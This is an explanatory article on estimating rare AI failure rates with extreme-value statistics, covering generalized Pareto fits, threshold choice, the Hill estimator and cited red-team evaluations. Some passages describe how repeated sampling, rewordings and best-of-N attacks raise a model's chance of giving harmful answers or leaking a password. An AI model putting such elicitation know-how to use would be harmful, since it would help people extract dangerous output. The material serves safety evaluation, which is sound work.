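# Estimating rare AI failure rates with conditional extreme-value methods

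## Why rare failures must be extrapolated, and the statistics involved

Extreme-value methods are statistical techniques for estimating how often a quantity reaches levels at or beyond the edge of the available data. Hydrologists use them to estimate how high a river may rise once in a hundred years, and banks and insurers to estimate how much they could lose on a very bad day. More recently, evaluators of AI systems have begun using them to estimate small failure rates. A failure rate is the probability that one use of a system, drawn from a stated distribution of uses, produces a given failure, such as a chat model giving workable instructions for making a toxic gas. The evaluator gives each test input a risk score, a continuous number that measures how close the system comes to failing on it (higher is worse), then fits a curve to the highest scores and extends it to scores that no test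 produced. Conditional versions do this for a particular kind of input, or take into account another measurement or the recent past.

### What a clean test run can establish

Measuring a rare failure rate by counting failures takes a very large number of tests. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n. An evaluator who sees n passes and no failures can reject, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this probability smaller than 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A thousand tests without a failure therefore give an upper bound of about 0.3%. Bringing the bound below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one test fails.

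*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, traces bounds of this kind to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule to fellow surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death or a complication.

AI tests have the same limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the bound to AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts written to provoke harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would still pass the whole set 59% of the time, and a model that fails on one in 10,000 would pass it 95% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, the second model would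 still pass 37% of the time.

These figures assume independent tests, but benchmark prompts often come in families written from one template. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 between results within a family, a standard correction that Kaur cites reduces the effective sample size from 520 prompts to about 150. The prompts must also resemble real use. Without some assumption linking the two, seeing no failures on the test prompts puts no bound on the failure rate in deployment.

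Measuring a failure rate takes more tests than bounding it. To estimate a rate p to within 10% of its true value with 95% confidence, an evaluator has to see several hundred failures. This requires about 384/p tests by the usual normal approximation, or roughly 480/p according to *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025). At a failure rate of one in a million, that is about 400 to 500 million tests.

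Even rates this low matter because people use these systems so heavily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A billion uses at a failure rate of one in a million produce about a thousand failures. The chance of at least one failure in n independent uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which at this rate reaches 63% after a million uses and 95% after three million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise notes that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into eventual certainties. The 3/n bound follows from the same formula, so ruling out a one-in-a-million rate with 95% confidence takes about three million tests without a failure, as many as the uses that would give a 95% chance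 of at least one failure in deployment.

### From pass and fail to a score

A pass-or-fail result omits most of the information a test could provide. For example, a model that flatly refuses to give a dangerous recipe passes, and so does a model that comes within a sentence of giving it.

Suppose a classifier scores a chat model's replies for harmfulness on an open-ended scale. Ordinary conversations score around 0, and a score above 12 counts as a failure. Scores tend to be higher in long conversations and in languages that were scarce in the model's safety training. An evaluator runs 10,000 test conversations. The highest score is 8.7, so there are no failures, and the 3/n bound allows a failure rate of up to three in 10,000. But 100 of the conversations scored above 4, and the distribution of their scores between 4 and 8.7 is evidence about how often scores would exceed 12.

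Jones and colleagues used another risk score, the elicitation probability, which is the probability that an output sampled for one fixed input shows the failure. A query that has not yet produced a harmful answer can still have a score of one in a thousand.

Two functions describe the upper end of such scores. The survival function, S(x) = P(X > x), gives the share of cases that score above a level x. A quantile is the same relation read backwards: it is the score that a stated fraction of cases stays below. The 99% quantile in the example is 4, because one conversation in a hundred scores above 4. For rare events it is convenient to write Q(n) for the level that one case in n exceeds, so that

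S(Q(n)) = 1/n.

S(12) is the fraction of conversations whose score passes 12, which here is the failure rate. Q(1,000,000) is the score that one conversation in a million passes, and it can be found by inverting S. Hydrologists call Q(n) a return level and n the return period, and *Extremal Analysis of Flooding Risk and Management* (2021) obtains return levels for floods by the same inversion. Return levels are easiest to interpret when the distribution stays the same over time, which is why *New estimation methods for extremal bivariate return curves* (2021) restricts its definition to that case.

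The worst of n independent cases has about a 63% chance of exceeding Q(n), the level that one case in n exceeds on average. This follows from setting x = Q(n) in the formula 1 − P(X ≤ x)^n, which gives the chance that the worst case exceeds x. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this formula for the worst query in a deployment. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance that a million conversations will all stay below some level needs the level that only one conversation in about 20 million exceeds.

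We can estimate S directly only within the range of the data. In 10,000 conversations, the smallest nonzero share we can observe is one in 10,000, and the observed share above 8.7 is zero. Estimating S above 8.7 requires a model of the tail.

### The generalized Pareto limit

Extreme-value theory supplies one. Choose a high threshold u, keep only the scores above it, and look at the excesses, the amounts by which those scores pass u. For a very wide class of distributions, the excesses follow one family of curves more and more closely as u rises, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The family is the generalized Pareto distribution:

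P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ), for y > 0.

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess. The tail index γ measures how slowly the tail thins out (much of the literature writes ξ for it). When γ is zero the right-hand side becomes exp(−y/σ). Multiplying by the share of scores above the threshold turns the formula into an estimate of the survival function beyond the data:

S(u + y) ≈ S(u) · (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ).

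The family is suitable for extrapolation because if excesses over u follow it exactly, then excesses over any higher threshold v also follow it, with the same γ and with scale σ + γ(v − u) (Belzile and Davison, 2026, *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*). The tail above 10 would then have the same shape as the tail above 4.

The sign of γ separates three kinds of tail.

A positive γ means a heavy tail. A familiar example is the Pareto distribution, which economists use to model large fortunes. Doubling the level divides the share of cases above it by a fixed factor, 2^(1/γ), so when γ = 0.5, cases above the doubled level are only four times as rare. Student's t distribution also has this kind of tail.

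When γ is zero, the tail is of exponential type. For the exponential distribution, the share of values above a threshold falls by the same factor each time the threshold rises by a fixed amount, and the generalized Pareto form holds exactly at every threshold. The normal distribution also has γ = 0, but the generalized Pareto form describes its tail only in the limit, as the threshold increases.

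When γ is negative, the tail has an upper limit σ/|γ| above the threshold. For example, the excesses of a uniform distribution over any threshold are also uniform, which corresponds to γ = −1.

In the running example, 1% of scores exceed the threshold of 4, and we assume σ = 1. The table shows the results of extending the curve with three similar values of γ.

| Tail index γ | Estimated failure rate (score above 12) | Score that one conversation in a million exceeds |
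|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | about 1 in 1 billion | 10.0 |
| 0 | about 1 in 300,000 | 13.2 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 36,000 | 19.1 |

A highest score of 8.7 in 10,000 conversations is unremarkable under all three. We also cannot reliably distinguish them with 100 excesses, because the standard error of an estimated γ near zero is then about 0.1. Varying γ by one standard error either side of zero moves the estimated failure rate between one in 36,000 and one in a billion, even if the model is correct.

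Ahn and colleagues give a similar warning. For a data set with mean 10 and variance 2, a fitted normal distribution puts about four cases in a million above 16.3, while a fitted generalized Pareto distribution puts about a thousand times as many there. They also found that, for heavy-tailed data and a required accuracy of 10%, their generalized Pareto estimator needed more samples than counting did when the probability was around one in a million or higher. Counting is therefore safer when an evaluator can run enough tests. Extrapolation is useful when the evaluator can run only a few thousand tests and an estimate within a factor of ten would help.

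The theorem also guarantees only that the approximation becomes good as the threshold rises, without specifying how high the threshold must be. For averages, the error in the central limit theorem shrinks like 1/√n under broad conditions. *The PORTSEA (Portuguese School of Extremes and Applications)* (2024) points out that extremes have no comparable general result, because the speed of convergence depends on the tail. For the largest value in a normal sample, the error shrinks only like 1/log n (*Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model*, 2019), so going from a thousand observations to a million only halves the error. *Metastatistics of Extreme Values and its Application in Hydrology* (2012) notes that for some distributions even a million observations may not be enough.

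The normal distribution shows how much this can distort a forecast. Its limiting γ is zero, but at the level that one case in a hundred exceeds, its tail bends as if γ were about −0.13, and at the one-in-a-million level the figure is still −0.04. The true probability of exceeding 4.75 standard deviations is one in a million. A curve that matches the tail at the one-in-a-hundred level and is extended to that point gives one in 80 million, which is far too low. Keeping the same scale but setting γ to its theoretically correct value of zero gives one in 64,000, which is too high.

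*Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) concludes that extrapolations far beyond the data are inevitably biased, because the fitted shape keeps changing as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold reduces this bias but leaves fewer excesses to fit, while lowering it includes scores that are not extreme. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing the threshold.

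### Three meanings of "conditional"

So far the scores have come from all conversations pooled together. Their upper end is the unconditional tail, which may be the wrong tail for the question. Suppose 90% of conversations are in English and fail once in a million, and 10% are in Welsh and fail once in 10,000. The pooled failure rate is about one in 92,000. That rate is correct for a deployment with the same mix, but it understates the risk to Welsh speakers by a factor of nine. If the Welsh share doubles, the pooled rate nearly doubles.

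Conditioning is the remedy, but the literature uses the word for different things.

Most often, the analyst conditions on ordinary values of other variables, and only the score is extreme. For example, the analyst might want a conditional quantile for forty-turn conversations in Welsh, meaning the score that 99.9% of such conversations stay below. Neither the language nor the length is unusual in itself, and the analyst can collect as many of these conversations as the budget allows. Estimating the quantile is then the same tail problem as before, but with a smaller sample.

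In work on several variables at once, "conditional" tends to mean that another variable is itself extreme. For example, we might estimate how high harmfulness scores go among the longest 1 in 10,000 conversations, or what score one classifier will give a reply when a second classifier gives it its highest score ever. Data are scarce at the extremes of both variables, and the answer depends on tail dependence, the tendency of two variables to be extreme together. Ordinary correlation does not determine tail dependence. *Penultimate Analysis* cites a 1960 result by Sibuya that, for two correlated normal variables, the correlation between their sample maxima falls to zero in the limit. Length and harmfulness could rise together across everyday conversations but be almost unrelated at their extremes, or the reverse.

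Forecasters, especially in finance, usually condition on the recent past. Large losses tend to follow large losses, so the chance of a bad day tomorrow depends on how the market behaved this week. For the chat model, a forecaster would similarly ask how high the next reply may score when the last three replies in the same conversation all scored above 4, or how high this week's scores may go after last week's software update. Belzile and Davison say the two most common complications in practice are clusters of high values close together in time and non-stationarity, which means that the distribution of scores changes over time.

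All three questions can arise in a single conversation, such as one in Welsh that has run to 2,000 turns and whose last reply scored 8. The three estimates need different data and different models, and there is no reason to expect them to agree. The finance term "conditional value-at-risk" refers to something different again, the average loss among cases that exceed a chosen quantile.

### From floods to language models

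Extreme-value theory began with maxima, such as the highest flood of each year. Fréchet published a limit result for them in 1927, and Fisher and Tippett followed in 1928. Gnedenko extended the theory in 1943, and Gumbel published a book in the same line of work in 1958. In the early 1970s researchers turned from yearly maxima to all values above a threshold, which discards less data. Balkema and de Haan in 1974 and Pickands in 1975 supplied the generalized Pareto limit, and practical methods of fitting it followed between 1984 and 1990. Rainfall and floods remain the standard test cases. Belzile and Davison test their threshold rules on rainfall from 3,311 wet summer days in Padova between 1878 and 2016.

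Financial analysts adopted the same tools. For example, *Bayesian Extreme Value Analysis of Stock Exchange Data* (2018) fits a generalized Pareto tail to daily losses of more than 3.3% on a South African share index to estimate the 99.5% quantile, on which insurers base their reserves. Rain gauges and stock exchanges record the quantity of interest directly, which is an advantage over AI evaluation, where the evaluator of a language model has to devise a score.

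Extreme-value theory had scattered uses in machine learning before language models became the main subject. Weng and colleagues applied it to the robustness of image classifiers in 2018, and in 2024 Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. Zhou (2026) recounts both in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*.

Jones and colleagues made the first forecasts of rare language-model failures at deployment scale in February 2025. They extended a straight line through the ten highest scores of a small evaluation set to deployments up to a thousand times larger. Some later work has been critical. Zhou tested whether γ distinguishes between models with similar average toxicity, fixing the rules of the analysis in advance and running 30,000 prompts through each of four open-weight models. A pilot with 2,000 prompts had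 shown a large difference in γ between a model and a slightly perturbed copy of itself. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was a thirtieth as large.

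## Choosing the failure rate, the risk score and the conditions

Before fitting a tail, an evaluator has to decide which inputs count as uses of the system, which outputs count as failures, what number measures closeness to failure, and whether to forecast for all traffic together or for particular kinds of it. Any of these decisions can change the forecast tenfold or more.

### Which input arrives and which output the model samples

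Whether a language model fails depends on which input it receives and which output it samples for that input, and both are random. The elicitation probability p(x) is the chance that an output sampled for a fixed input x shows the failure. The failure rate is the average of p(x) over the inputs people send. A failure rate of one in a million could mean that one input in a million always makes the model fail, or that every input makes it fail once in a million samples.

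Tests that sample one output per input cannot distinguish these cases. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but rose to only 64%, and Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 1.0% to 27%.

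The elicitation probability also depends on the sampling settings. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that failure probabilities for fixed prompts rose steadily with temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and stayed above zero at low temperatures. Failure rates should therefore be reported with the temperature, the model version and any system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

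An estimate of the failure rate should also specify the judge that decides what counts as a failure. The judge in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* grades answers on five levels from 0 to 1, and the paper counts 0.75 and above as harmful. A different cut-off would give a different rate. False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless outputs, an input with a true elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will appear to have a probability of about 11 in 10,000.

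The distribution of inputs is harder to specify. Jones and colleagues had another model write 100,000 attacks for each dangerous question they studied. Their failure rates are therefore per attack from that model, and may be far from the rate in public traffic. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) likewise uses a separate model to define a reproducible reference distribution of prompts. The paper contrasts this with adversarial search, which finds severe failures but doesn't estimate how likely they are to occur.

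Small differences in wording matter too. On Phi-4, a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had an estimated elicitation probability of about one in a million, but the estimate for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings was 19%. An evaluation set with a single phrasing of each request therefore provides little evidence about failure rates for users who phrase it differently.

### Three quantities to forecast

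Suppose a deployment receives n inputs, x₁ to xₙ. Jones and colleagues define three measures of its risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n inputs, max p(xᵢ).
- Behavior frequency is the fraction of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ, P(p(x) > τ).
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model gives one output per input, 1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂))…(1 − p(xₙ)).

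Aggregate risk can be large even when worst-query risk is tiny. If 100,000 inputs each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63%. The worst-query risk is only one in 100,000, and the behavior frequency is zero at any threshold above that.

In a second system, one input in 100,000 always produces the failure and the rest never do. Its failure rate is the same as the first system's, and 100,000 randomly drawn inputs again have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. But its worst-query risk is 100% whenever one of the bad inputs is among them. The developer could in principle find and block those inputs, whereas blocking particular inputs would not help with the first system.

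The two systems also respond differently to retries. An attacker who sends one randomly chosen prompt 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of success against the first system and a 0.001% chance against the second. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studies the general case. For one input, the chance that k attempts all miss is (1 − p(x))^k, which falls exponentially with k. Averaged over a benchmark, this chance often falls only as a power of k, because some inputs have very small elicitation probabilities. The paper found this pattern for frontier systems on 159 harmful prompts, except for Llama 3 8B. Anyone forecasting the chance of a failure in n uses should therefore say whether those uses are n fresh inputs or n attempts at the same one.

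The choice between the three measures depends on the harm. Aggregate risk suits failures so serious that even one is unacceptable. Worst-query risk matters when people can share a prompt that causes the failure, and behavior frequency measures how common such prompts are. Behavior frequency is also the natural measure for a system that always gives its most likely answer. Jones and colleagues tested misaligned choices with two-option questions and a threshold of 0.5, because a model that always picks the more likely option makes the bad choice exactly when that choice's probability exceeds 0.5.

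Worst-query risk depends only on the upper tail of the distribution, but aggregate risk depends on every input. Jones and colleagues therefore simulate aggregate risk by drawing most elicitation probabilities from the evaluation set and only the highest from the fitted tail.

### Where a continuous score comes from

Extreme-value methods need a risk score with enough detail near the top to fit a curve. The table compares four ways of getting one.

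| Risk score | Cost per input | Noise | Gap from real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability of chosen tokens | One run of the network over the text, with access to token probabilities | None from sampling | Misses other wordings of the same failure |
| Fraction of failures in k sampled outputs | k outputs and k verdicts | Relative error of about 1/√(kp) | The judge's mistakes |
| Classifier's score for one output | One output and one run of the classifier | Varies with the sampled output | The scale may not follow severity |
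| Agent's expected regret | An exact solution of the task, or many episodes | None if exact, otherwise falls as 1/√(episodes) | The reward may omit the harm, and averages hide rare disasters |

A language model assigns a probability to each next token, so the probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Jones and colleagues used this to score how likely a model was to output one particular sentence containing dangerous information, so the same facts in a different order would not count. They also tried the probability of a single key word, given the query and the start of the sentence. This gives higher values, but it assumes an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer.

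A score that covers only a few tokens can miss many failures. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) instructed models never to reveal a password and scored each prompt by the probability that the first token of the reply was the password. As a check, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model with four billion parameters. The model leaked the password in 388 replies, but 170 of those leaks (44%) came only after the first token, so the score did not count them.

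Repeated sampling can count any output that the judge recognises as a failure, but it is expensive. With 10,000 inputs and 100 samples each, the evaluator must generate and judge a million outputs. Even then, small elicitation probabilities mostly appear as zero:

| True elicitation probability | Chance of no failures in 100 samples |
|---|---|
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 90% |
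| 0.01% | 99% |

When an input's true failure rate is below about 0.7%, 100 samples will probably contain no failures, giving an estimate of zero. If a failure does appear, the estimate is at least 1%, which is at least ten times too high for an input whose true rate is 0.1%.

These errors can make the scores appear to have a tail when the true probabilities have none. Suppose 10,000 inputs all have an elicitation probability of exactly 0.1%. With 100 samples each, about 9,050 inputs will score zero, 905 will score 1%, 45 will score 2%, and one or two will score 3%. An evaluator who fitted a tail to these scores would be extrapolating from sampling noise.

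Taking more samples from the highest scorers would expose the problem. The evaluator should estimate their probabilities from the new outputs alone, because their first-round scores were high partly by luck. This would still miss inputs that scored zero by bad luck. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ranks these inputs for deeper sampling under a fixed budget, using the results so far and similarities between prompts. Importance sampling can also reduce the number of samples each input needs.

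Another approach is to model all the counts together. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that success probabilities follow a beta distribution across harmful queries. This is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β. The paper fits them to the number of successes in a few attempts per query. Under this assumption, the average chance of at least one success in N attempts at the same query is

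1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. For large N, the fraction of queries that withstand every attempt shrinks like N^(−α), so with α = 0.3, ten times as many attempts halves it. The method gets some information from the zeros, since their number affects the fit. But if nearly all the counts are zero, they cannot show whether the true probabilities follow a beta distribution, and a good fit to the many safe queries does not guarantee a good fit to the few dangerous ones.

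Scoring one sampled output with a classifier avoids the need to estimate p(x). The score then depends on both the input and the output, and the failure rate is the fraction of uses that score above the failure cut-off. The chat-model example in the previous section works this way. However, a single high score could come from a dangerous input or from an unlikely bad output, so it gives no estimate of worst-query risk. A judge with only five grades is also too coarse for fitting a tail.

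Some failures have a natural scale, so the evaluator can measure them without asking a judge how bad the answer was. For example, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* estimates how often prompts make a model consume extreme amounts of resources.

For an agent that acts over many steps, Schwarzer and Niekum use expected regret, the difference between the best achievable return on a task and the agent's average return. Their agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps, and they could calculate its regret exactly because the grid is small and its rules are known. For most real tasks, nobody knows the best achievable return. In a second version, they used the negative of the average return over up to 16 sampled episodes per layout, which doesn't require an optimal solution but adds noise. Averaging over episodes can also hide a rare, severe failure. An agent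 that loses 100 points once in 1,000 episodes has the same expected regret as one that loses 0.1 points in every episode.

### Putting a bounded score on an open scale

A line fitted to elicitation probabilities can extrapolate to values above 1, which no probability can reach. Suppose one input in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.5, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.8. Extending the line by the same 0.3 step gives 1.1 at the one-in-10,000 level.

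Evaluators avoid this by transforming the score, fitting the tail on the new scale and converting the forecast back. One option is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Jones and colleagues use −log(−log p). Both transformations increase with p, so they keep the inputs in the same order, and they map the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. In the example, a straight line gives 94% on the log-odds scale and 93% on the −log(−log p) scale.

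The two scales agree here because near p = 1 both behave like −log(1 − p). At small probabilities they differ greatly. Suppose instead that one input in 100 exceeds one in a million, and one input in 1,000 exceeds one in 10,000. Extending a straight line gives these forecasts:

| Fraction of inputs above the forecast | Forecast from log-odds | Forecast from −log(−log p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.2% |
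| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 1.7% |

After two more steps the forecasts differ by a factor of 30, so choosing a transform means making an assumption about the tail. Jones and colleagues motivate theirs by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the prediction error tends to fall in a straight line against the logarithm of computing power. This makes a straight line plausible, but only data can show whether a particular model's scores follow one.

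Both transforms also change the tail index γ. If the fraction of inputs scoring above p shrinks like (1 − p)^a as p approaches 1, γ is −1/a for the raw score and zero for the transformed score. An evaluator who reports γ should therefore say which scale they used.

Neither transform can correct a poor measurement. A measured failure rate of zero becomes minus infinity, so inputs with no observed failures have no usable score. When fewer than ten queries had shown any failures after 100 samples, Jones and colleagues raised the number of samples to 500. If a classifier gives bad and very bad outputs nearly the same score, transforming the scores still won't separate them well, as Schwarzer and Niekum's results for one toxicity classifier suggest.

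### Choosing the conditions

A pooled rate can understate a risk by far more than the factor of nine in the earlier Welsh example. Suppose that in 1% of a system's traffic the model can run commands on the user's computer, and that these uses fail once in 1,000. The other 99% fail once in 10 million. The pooled failure rate is

0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.0000001 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. That is a hundred times too low for the uses with command access and a hundred times too high for the rest.

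Separating the two kinds of use makes the larger risk easier to measure. A random sample of 10,000 uses would include about 100 with command access, and the evaluator would expect only 0.1 failures among them. If all 10,000 tests had command access, the evaluator would expect ten failures and could estimate the rate by counting. The evaluator would still need to test about 300,000 ordinary uses without a failure before the 3/n bound showed that they add no more than one in 100,000 to the pooled rate.

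A conditioning variable is useful for forecasting only if its value is known at deployment. The language of a request and the tools available to the model are known before the model answers. The final length of a conversation is not known at the start, and a reviewer decides whether a prompt was an attack only after the model has answered. An evaluator could still use such variables to explain past failures, but would have to predict their values separately to forecast failures in future use.

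The evaluator also has to choose the conditions before seeing the results. Suppose 10,000 test inputs fall into 20 groups of equal size, all with a true failure rate of one in 1,000. Each group would average half a failure, but there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one group will have three or more, which is at least six times the true rate. Someone who looked for the worst group after the test would then find a pattern produced by chance. A suspicious group is a good reason to run new tests, but the estimate should come from those new tests.

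Each added condition leaves fewer test inputs in each group. If language, conversation length and tool access have ten levels each, there are 1,000 combinations, and 10,000 test inputs give an average of ten per combination. That is too few to fit a separate tail for each one, so an evaluator must either use a few broad groups or fit a model that shares information across combinations.

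## Fitting the tail of the risk scores

Suppose an evaluator computes a risk score for each of 2,000 test inputs. One hundred of them score above 5, and the evaluator wants to know the score that only one input in 100,000 exceeds. The test set probably contains no input that extreme, so the evaluator has to estimate that score by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the 100 highest scores.

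### The fitting procedure

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a threshold u and note the fraction ζ of scores above it. Here u = 5 and ζ = 0.05.
2. Estimate the scale σ and the tail index γ from the excesses over u.
3. Check that the fitted curve matches the excesses.
4. Repeat with other thresholds and see how much the estimates move.
5. Extend the curve to the level or probability of interest.

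The standard method for the second step is maximum likelihood, which picks the values of σ and γ that make the observed excesses most probable. For m excesses y₁ to yₘ, a computer searches for the σ and γ that maximise

−m·ln σ − (1 + 1/γ)·Σ ln(1 + γyᵢ/σ).

If we fix γ at zero, no search is necessary, because the best σ is simply the average excess.

For the third step, evaluators often plot the observed excesses against the values the fitted curve predicts for them. If the curve fits well, the points should lie near a straight line. The Anderson–Darling test measures the mismatch, giving extra weight to the two ends of the distribution, and a small p-value is evidence against the curve. Both checks cover only the range of the data, so they can't show whether the curve is right above the highest score.

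For the last step, set the fitted survival function equal to a target probability p and solve for the score:

q = u + (σ/γ)·[(ζ/p)^γ − 1].

When γ is zero, this becomes q = u + σ·ln(ζ/p). An evaluator who has a failure cut-off and wants the failure rate can use the survival formula directly.

### How much the forecast depends on γ

In the example, ζ/p is 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,000. Suppose the fit gives σ = 1. As in the chat-model example, small changes in γ then move the forecast a long way:

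| Tail index γ | Score that one input in 100,000 exceeds | Probability of a score above 13.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 10.7 | about 3 in 10 billion |
| 0 | 13.5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 18.4 | about 1 in 10,000 |

For γ above −0.5, the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is about (1 + γ)/√m, a result that Zhou takes from a 1987 paper by Smith. With 100 excesses and γ near zero, the standard error is about 0.1, so the three rows are one standard error apart. If the failure cut-off is 13.5, the estimated failure rate differs by a factor of several hundred thousand between the top and bottom rows. At γ = −0.2, two standard errors below zero, the fitted curve has an upper limit of 10, which is below the cut-off, so the estimated failure rate is zero.

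The table overstates the uncertainty a little because it holds σ at 1. When the estimate of γ is too high, the estimate of σ tends to be too low, and the two errors partly cancel. Setting σ to 1.1 in the top row and 0.9 in the bottom row narrows the range of forecasts from 10.7–18.4 to 11.3–17.1. Error in ζ, the fraction above the threshold, has little effect. If the true fraction were 10% higher, the forecast at γ = 0 would rise by 0.1.

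More data reduces the uncertainty slowly. With 1,600 excesses, which require 32,000 test inputs at this threshold, the standard error of γ falls to 0.025. Varying γ by one standard error either side of zero then gives a probability of exceeding 13.5 between about one in 290,000 and one in 45,000, still a factor of six.

Another option is to assume that γ is exactly zero, as the Gumbel-tail method does. With 100 excesses, this reduces the standard error of the forecast level from about 2.9 to about 0.9. But if the true γ were 0.1, an exponential curve fitted by maximum likelihood would forecast about 14.5 on average, when the actual level is 18.4, and the narrow confidence interval would not account for this error.

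### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces bias but increases noise. To see how much, suppose an evaluator has 10,000 normally distributed scores and wants to estimate the level that one score in a million exceeds. The true level is 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. The table gives the forecast from a generalized Pareto curve with the same mean and variance as the true excesses over the threshold, so its error is entirely bias. The last column gives the approximate standard error that sampling would add.

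| Share of scores above the threshold | Excesses | γ of the matched curve | Forecast level | Standard error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | −0.13 | 4.37 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 100 | −0.09 | 4.62 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 10 | −0.07 | 4.73 | 1.1 |

The lowest threshold has the smallest total error here. But its bias of about 0.4 is larger than its standard error, so a confidence interval calculated from the fit would often miss the true level. An evaluator who treated 4.37 as the one-in-a-million level would understate the risk by a factor of about six, because about six scores in a million exceed it. At the highest threshold the bias is almost gone, but the forecast is too noisy to use.

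With real scores nobody knows the true level, so evaluators can't read the bias from a table like this one. Instead, they usually plot the estimated γ against the threshold. Since γ stays the same above any threshold where the generalized Pareto form holds, they look for the lowest threshold above which the plot is roughly flat.

A flat stretch is weaker evidence than it looks. All the scores above the 97% quantile are also above the 95% quantile, so estimates at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data and tend to agree even when both are wrong. The plot can be especially misleading for a normal distribution, because γ drifts towards zero so slowly that the plot can look flat well before γ gets there. Reporting the forecast over a range of thresholds is therefore safer than reporting it only at the threshold that looks best.

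### The Hill estimator

For heavy tails there is a simpler method, which Hill published in 1975. Sort the N scores from highest to lowest, X₁ ≥ X₂ ≥ …, and average the log-ratios of the top m to the next one down:

γ̂ = (1/m)·Σ ln(Xᵢ/Xₘ₊₁), for i from 1 to m.

The extrapolation formula that goes with it is

q = Xₘ₊₁·(m/(Np))^γ̂.

This is the earlier formula with Xₘ₊₁ as the threshold, m/N as ζ, and σ set to γu. The Hill estimator therefore has one fewer parameter than the generalized Pareto fit and a smaller standard error, about γ/√m. With γ = 0.2 and 100 excesses, the standard error is 0.02, compared with 0.12 for the generalized Pareto fit.

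However, the method assumes γ is positive. The logarithms in the average are never negative, so the estimate can't be either. If the scores in our example have an exponential tail above 5 with σ = 1, the true γ is zero, but the Hill estimate will be around 0.17. The forecast for the one-in-100,000 level is then 21.3, while the true level is 13.5.

The Hill estimate also depends on where zero is on the score scale. If we add 10 to every score, the tail keeps the same shape, but the estimate falls to about 0.06. Subtracting the 10 from the resulting forecast gives 15.6. This dependence is a serious drawback because many risk scores, including log-odds and the outputs of most reward models, have no natural zero. The generalized Pareto fit avoids the problem because it uses only the excesses.

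As with the threshold, the evaluator has to choose m, and can plot γ̂ against m to look for a range where the estimate is stable. If the tail is exponential, γ̂ declines slowly as the cut-off rises, which is easy to mistake for noise around a small positive value.

### Three false positives in a toxicity test

Zhou's study of four open-weight models shows how easily an estimate of γ can mislead. Zhou looked for a pair of these models that were equally toxic both on average and in their worst tenth of answers, but had different tail indices. The four models had 3 to 12 billion parameters, and the prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of sentence openings. Detoxify, a text classifier, estimated the probability that each completion was toxic.

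Before the full runs, Zhou fixed five checks that any pair of models had to pass:

- The 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean score lies within ±0.1 on the log-odds scale.
- The interval for the difference in the average of the worst tenth lies within ±0.2.
- Each model has at least 500 excesses.
- The Anderson–Darling test does not reject the generalized Pareto fit for either model (p > 0.05).
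- Moving the threshold up or down by two percentage points, for example from the 97% quantile to the 95% or 99% quantile, changes each model's γ by less than 0.05.

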